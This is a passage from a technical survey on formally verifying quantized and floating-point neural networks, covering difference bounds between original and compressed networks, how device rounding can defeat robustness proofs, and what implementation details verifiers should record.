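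Most of these widths are too large to be useful. In their ACAS Xu experiments, Zhang and colleagues asked for error bounds between 0.05 and 0.4, which correspond to intervals no wider than 0.1 to 0.8. The smallest average width in this table is 1.4.

The method analyses the two networks separately and subtracts at the end, so it loses the cancellation that made difference analysis attractive. Debbas and colleagues tried letting the networks share their input noise terms, but the average width hardly changed (361.18 with sharing and 361.11 without). One likely reason is that each network still added its own noise terms in every hidden layer, and those could not cancel.

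### Choosing bit widths

Engineers usually choose a bit width by measuring accuracy, but a difference bound lets them choose one with a guarantee. In the small network above, rounding the two hidden activations accounts for about two thirds of the final interval's width of 0.362. Giving those activations two more fractional bits, without changing any weights, would reduce the width to 0.178. Engineers can repeat this calculation for each layer to find where extra bits help most, and the result is sound as long as the final interval is small enough for the margin.

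Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022), in *CEG4N*, automate the choice with a loop:

1. A genetic algorithm looks for the smallest total number of bits, chosen separately for each layer, at which the quantized network agrees with the original on a list of known inputs.
2. The model checker ESBMC searches specified regions for an input on which the two networks predict different classes.
3. If it finds one, the loop adds that input to the list and returns to step 1. Otherwise, the bit widths are final.

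The check compares predicted classes directly, so it needs no margin. For five ACAS Xu networks, the loop assigned 5 to 14 bits to each layer. The layers of one network got 6, 8, 7, 7, 9, 7 and 6 bits. These runs took minutes. Two small MNIST networks needed only 3 or 4 bits per layer, but the proofs covered changes to at most 10 of the 784 pixels. When all pixels could change, verification timed out.

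Every completed run finished in its first iteration, so the model checker never found a counterexample and the experiments didn't test the refinement step. The guarantee also applies only to the regions Matos and colleagues checked, which were around one sample per class. On a network for classifying irises, quantization reduced accuracy from 93% to 83% even though every check succeeded, so the original and quantized networks must disagree somewhere outside those regions.

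CEG4N quantizes only the weights and biases. Both networks run in double-precision arithmetic, so the chosen bit widths might not preserve the predictions on an integer device, which also rounds its activations. In the small example from *QEBVerif*, with a radius of 1 around the inputs 9 and 6, the largest error is 0.067 when the hidden activations are rounded and 0.044 when they are not.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using error bounds from QEBVerif, which models activation rounding, to help choose the best bit width. On 90 regions around MNIST images, the 8-bit version of a network with 100 hidden neurons was more robust than the 4-bit version and generally had much smaller errors. This is only a correlation in one network, and a smaller error doesn't guarantee robustness unless the margin is large enough.

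### Guarantees for most inputs

Worst-case bounds reject a quantized network if even one input in the region exceeds the permitted error. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, argue that this is often too strict for compressed networks and certify a share of the inputs instead. For an error tolerance $\epsilon$ and a level $\gamma$, the certificate guarantees

$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-f'(x)|\le\epsilon\big)\ge\gamma,$$

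where $f$ is the original network, $f'$ is the compressed one and $x$ is a random input from the region.

SimCert computes linear upper and lower bounds on the difference between the networks, layer by layer, then uses Bernstein's inequality to bound the probability that a random input takes them outside the tolerance $\pm\epsilon$. Earlier work used Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of a random variable, while Bernstein's also uses its variance. In the paper's example, $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1, the difference lies between $0.09x-0.45$ and $0.03x+0.40$, and $\epsilon$ is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the difference stays within tolerance for 13.9% of inputs, and Bernstein's for 23.6%. Both figures are very conservative. The upper bound never exceeds 0.43, and the lower bound stays above −0.5 whenever $x$ is greater than about −0.56, so the difference is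 certain to stay within tolerance for about 78% of inputs.

On an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 neurons, where 15 pixels could vary, SimCert certified an average radius of 0.032 of the pixel range at $\gamma=99.99\%$, compared with 0.021 from Hoeffding's inequality. On a pruned CIFAR-10 network, from which some neurons had been removed, SimCert's certified radii at the same $\gamma$ were 9% to 20% larger than those from a worst-case method.

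That is a modest gain for a much weaker guarantee. If 15 pixels can each take 7 values, there are about 4.7 trillion possible images, and 0.01% of them is 475 million. An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random and needs only one of these. The certificate also assumes that the pixels vary independently, which might be true of noise but not of an attack. It therefore suits random sensor noise better than adversarial robustness. Like CEG4N, SimCert models changes to the weights but not the rounding of activations.

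### When the indirect route is worthwhile

For a single robustness question about a quantized network, verifying that network directly is probably better than using δ-equivalence, which requires encoding two networks instead of one and proving a larger margin for the original network. EQV, a direct verifier from Huang and colleagues, settled nearly 88% of the queries about a network with 1,024 hidden neurons at radius 4, within 30 minutes each.

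The indirect route can also fail on a robust network even when both proofs are exact. The smallest margin and the largest error may occur at different inputs, but the $2\delta$ rule combines them as if they occurred together.

A difference bound is more useful when properties of the original network have already been proved. One bound can extend to the quantized network every property that the original satisfies by a large enough margin in that region. This also works for networks that output a number, such as a steering angle. Part of the verification can then be done with tools for real-valued networks, which handle larger models. The fast analyses take at most a few minutes, so an engineer can try them first and verify the quantized network directly only where the margin is too small.

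The original network's floating-point rounding does not matter in this argument, because the margin proof and the difference bound both refer to the network's real-valued idealization, which never has to run on a device. Rounding inside the verifier still matters. QEBVerif computes with 32-bit floating-point numbers and uses Gurobi for the hard cases, so its bounds are subject to the numerical risks described earlier.

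## Whether the encoded arithmetic is the arithmetic that runs

A bit-precise proof applies to the deployed network only if the device computes the function encoded in the formula on every input the proof covers. Researchers first examined how this can fail for floating-point networks, because most verifiers model the arithmetic as exact over the real numbers, while the device rounds after every operation.

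### A real-number proof defeated by rounding

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that rounding error alone can make a network misclassify an input despite a proof that it won't. Jia and Rinard used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, to prove MNIST and CIFAR-10 images robust. They then darkened each image until the verifier could barely prove it robust. Somewhere in the allowed region, the correct class's score was then so close to another's that a rounding error of about a millionth could change the prediction.

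They ran the networks with five implementations of convolution available in PyTorch, which give slightly different outputs for the same image. They tested 32 images from each dataset on each implementation, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of these, they found an image inside the proved region that the implementation assigned to another class. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, failed most often, in 32 of its 64 cases.

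Jia and Rinard chose images with almost no margin, so the 82 cases can't be used to estimate how often ordinary proofs fail. They argue that verifying a slightly larger radius than the one claimed is not a reliable fix, because nothing in the proof limits the size of the rounding error, and someone who chooses the weights can make that error much larger. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, could not prove any of the darkened MNIST images robust, so its looser bounds gave some protection. But it wrongly certified a network whose weights Jia and Rinard had designed to cause that mistake.

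### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain the output the deployed network computes.

A verifier that uses interval arithmetic rounds each lower bound down and each upper bound up so that its intervals contain the exact result, but they may not contain the result a device computes. In the earlier example of $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ in 32-bit floating point, a verifier that subtracts first makes no rounding error, so its interval contains only 1, the true sum. A device that works from left to right gets 0. The result also depends on precision, since a device with a 64-bit accumulator would get 1 in either order.

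Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit differences between the encoded arithmetic and the arithmetic that runs, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. They also proved that interval analysis and its variants, the usual way to achieve theoretical soundness, do not provide practical soundness. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, describes the networks as containing backdoors triggered by the execution environment rather than by a special input. The result matters most when the network comes from someone the user doesn't trust. It provides little evidence about how often an honestly trained network would fail.

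A verifier could model the device's exact order of operations, but that order is often unknown. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that parallel execution, a common way to speed up networks, can change the order. The usual file formats for networks don't specify the order.

### Replies for floating-point networks

One way to handle rounding error is to bound it and require a margin large enough to cover it. Murray does this for certificates based on a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the margin between two classes by at most $Ld$. If the margin at an image exceeds $L\varepsilon$, no input within $\varepsilon$ of the image changes the class in exact arithmetic. The constant usually overestimates the change, which may leave enough slack to absorb the rounding error.

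The encoded arithmetic doesn't always match the arithmetic that runs. Murray found that a formally verified certifier issued false certificates even though the certifier itself computes exactly. On ordinary 32-bit networks, these occurred only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, and a search over 8-bit images at the usual radii found none. But when the weights were altered to amplify rounding, the search refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates on MNIST and 370 (7.9%) on CIFAR-10. The altered MNIST network was still 98.3% accurate.

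A larger $L$ cannot solve the problem, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's check therefore has a separate term for rounding:

$$m_j(x)>L_j\varepsilon+D_j ,$$

where $m_j$ is the margin over class $j$ and $D_j$ bounds the effect of rounding on that margin throughout the region. The standard error bound for a sum holds for every order of addition, so this approach doesn't need to know the device's order. It does assume that each operation rounds to nearest, and it has to rule out overflow.

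The table shows the effect on verifiable accuracy. In the "measured" column, $D_j$ is tightened using higher-precision runs made before deployment. The last two columns give results for GPUPoly, an earlier verifier that also accounts for rounding. Its 32-bit figures favor GPUPoly because they undercount its rounding error. The two tools measure distance differently, so the fair comparison is how far each tool's accuracy falls below its own real-arithmetic figure.

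| Dataset | Real arithmetic | 32-bit | 32-bit, measured | GPUPoly, real | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% | 49.4% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% | 41.3% | 3.0% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 52.1% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 54.5% | 0.7% |

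Accounting for rounding did not worsen either tool's results at 64 bits, but at 16 bits neither tool could prove any image robust. The method does not cover fused operations or specialized accelerators, whose rounding may not match the method's assumptions.

Mixed-integer programming can also account for rounding. In *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) use intervals of real numbers to cover the rounding errors, then verify the resulting network with a mixed-integer program. Their tool, FMIPVerify, has handled only small networks, with images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. Its solver could also make its results unsound. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot warn that verifiers can lose soundness when they pass a problem to a mixed-integer solver, and they report unsound results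 from several leading verifiers. Their 2026 solver, JET, avoids this by using intervals with directed rounding throughout its search. But JET's constraints describe the real-valued idealization of the network, so they address theoretical soundness and not rounding on the device.

A third approach is to verify the network's C code, with its operations in the order the program specifies. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), general software verifiers performed poorly on this task. Without special models of the math library, ESBMC correctly settled 162 of 912 problems and gave no wrong answers. CBMC correctly settled 371 but reported violations in 121 problems that had none.

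### Why integer sums are easier

Integer addition never rounds, so the order of the additions doesn't affect the result as long as the accumulator doesn't overflow or saturate. In 32-bit integer arithmetic, for example, $2^{24}$, 1 and $-2^{24}$ add up to 1 in any order. A verifier can check in advance whether overflow or saturation is possible. The product of two signed 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384 in absolute value, so a 32-bit accumulator can safely add 131,071 of them, and few layers add close to that many.

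Even a floating-point processor can compute such sums exactly. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting activations to multiples of $s_0$ and weights to multiples of $s_1$. The exact sum is then a multiple of $s_0s_1$, and rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple removes any error smaller than $s_0s_1/2$. If $s_0$ and $s_1$ are both 1/16, this removes errors below 1/512.

Chen (2026), in *The Integer Alibi*, notes that some x86 processors without newer 8-bit instructions add products in pairs and saturate each sum to a signed 16-bit integer. If activations are unsigned, 200 × 100 + 200 × 100 should equal 40,000, but such a processor stores 32,767. A formula with an unlimited or 32-bit accumulator then describes a different function from the one the processor computes, and the processor's result can depend on which products it pairs.

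### Where integer networks can still differ

A network's output can still be inexact when its sums are exact, because the device has to rescale them. Chen tested this by running 8-bit language models with two matrix multiplication programs on the same graphics processor. In the largest test, switching programs changed all 64 generated texts. Random variation is an unlikely explanation, because in smaller tests on one of the models, each program gave identical results when Chen restarted it. When a layer received the same 8-bit inputs, the two programs' outputs differed by at most one step of the 16-bit output format. When Chen replaced the weight scales with powers of two, the outputs were identical in all 196 layers of one model and all 252 of another.

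Rounding can make the result depend on the order of multiplication. Suppose a device keeps two significant digits and multiplies the sum 9 by two scales of 0.16. Multiplying by one scale at a time gives 1.4 and then 0.22. Multiplying the scales together first gives 0.026 and then 0.23. Encodings that assume power-of-two scales, such as *QVIP*'s, avoid this problem when the device uses the same scales. An encoding for arbitrary scales, such as EQV's, must reproduce the device's multiplication and rounding.

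The rounding rule can matter just as much. *ZTA-Q* (2026), which describes a chip design for quantized networks, compared simplified versions of the rescaling step with TensorFlow Lite on 1,000 ImageNet images. Leaving out the rounding in the final shift caused almost as much deviation as leaving out all rounding, and much more than leaving out only the rounding after multiplication.

Binarized networks have similar risks at their inputs and outputs. Jia and Rinard round each input to a multiple of a step $s$ before the first layer. With a step of 16/255, a pixel of grey level 8 lies exactly halfway between 0 and 1 steps. It becomes 0 steps if the device rounds halves to the nearest even number and 1 step if it rounds them up.

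The last layer outputs real-valued scores. Jia and Rinard use the same batch-normalization scale for every class, which lets them compare two scores by counting. In one test, accuracy was 55.2% with the shared scale and 54.7% with separate scales. However, a device that computes the scores in floating point could round two nearly equal scores to a tie.

Between those layers, the remaining risk comes from the batch-normalization constants. Suppose a neuron's exact threshold is 3 but the conversion software computes 3.0000002. Rounding up gives 4, so the neuron no longer outputs +1 when its sum is 3. Such an error matters only if the threshold is extremely close to a sum the neuron can reach, and an encoder can check for these cases.

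### Simulated and native 8-bit execution

Engineers often evaluate a quantized network by simulating it in floating point. The simulation rounds each value to the 8-bit grid, converts it back to a floating-point number, and multiplies. An integer device multiplies first and applies the scales afterwards. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) notes that the two methods give identical results in exact arithmetic, but it found a small difference when the simulation used 32-bit floating point and generally a larger one with a 16-bit format.

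The difference can be larger on a real device. In the edge-computer run mentioned earlier, Rehman and Shafique compared their simulated 8-bit EEG classifiers with native versions on a Jetson Orin Nano. The table gives the results with and without PGD attacks.

| Network | Same prediction, unaltered | Same prediction, attacked | Change in accuracy, unaltered | Change in accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
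| EEGNet | 97.4% | 97.8% | −0.2 points | +0.2 points |
| ShallowConvNet | 94.9% | 95.0% | −0.9 points | +0.5 points |

About one in 20 of ShallowConvNet's predictions changed, but its accuracy changed by less than one percentage point because most of the changes cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. As with Rane's converted models, predictions would probably change less often on inputs with a robustness proof, but a proof about the simulation still doesn't apply to the native network.

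The device's software, TensorRT, also ran one of EEGNet's convolutions in 32-bit floating point, so a formula that models every layer as 8-bit would describe the wrong function.

Software errors can cause further differences. In *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?*, Yadav (2026) compared the 8-bit outputs of two microcontrollers with those of TensorFlow Lite's reference code, element by element, with no tolerance. The ESP32-S3 matched exactly, but only after Yadav fixed a memory error in the manufacturer's optimized code. The RP2040 first differed at a layer that averages values across the image. The desktop software used to measure the networks' accuracy didn't match the reference code either. A verifier could therefore encode the reference code exactly and still not describe what the RP2040 or the desktop program computes.

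### What a verifier should record

Jia and Rinard recommend that sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover. For an integer network, the statement should be detailed enough for someone else to reproduce every output bit. Here is an example for a device like the one Jacob and colleagues describe, with up to 784 inputs per neuron:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Number formats | unsigned 8-bit inputs, weights and activations; 32-bit biases |
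| Preprocessing | raw pixel values, with no rescaling |
| Accumulator | signed 32-bit; products total at most 50,979,600 in absolute value, and the biases are too small to cause overflow |
| Rescaling | the integer multiplier and shift for each layer; rounding to nearest, with halves up |
| Clamping | 0 to 255 after each hidden layer |
| Batch normalization | folded into the weights and biases before quantization |
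| Layers in other formats | none |
| Ties between classes | the lower-numbered class wins |
| Software | exact versions of the converter, compiler and optimized code |

Any floating-point layer needs more detail, including its precision, its order of addition and whether the device replaces extremely small numbers with zero. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces them with zero at 32 and 64 bits and offers no supported way to turn this off. *TAO* (2025) says that tools such as FPRev can work out an undocumented order of addition from the system's behaviour.

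The record should also include test inputs and the outputs expected from the encoding. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes a similar check, which runs each part of a network on a fixed input, repeats the run, and stores a hash of the integer output. It also reports how much the output differs from a floating-point reference. For bit-precise verification, the reference should instead be the encoded function, and the outputs should match exactly.

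A few matching outputs don't prove that two functions are equal, but some parts of the computation are small enough to test on every possible input. In the example above, the rescaling step takes a single number, which has about 102 million possible values if we ignore the bias. A computer can try them all for each layer. This could still miss a memory error like the one Yadav fixed, because its effect can depend on what else the program has stored in memory.
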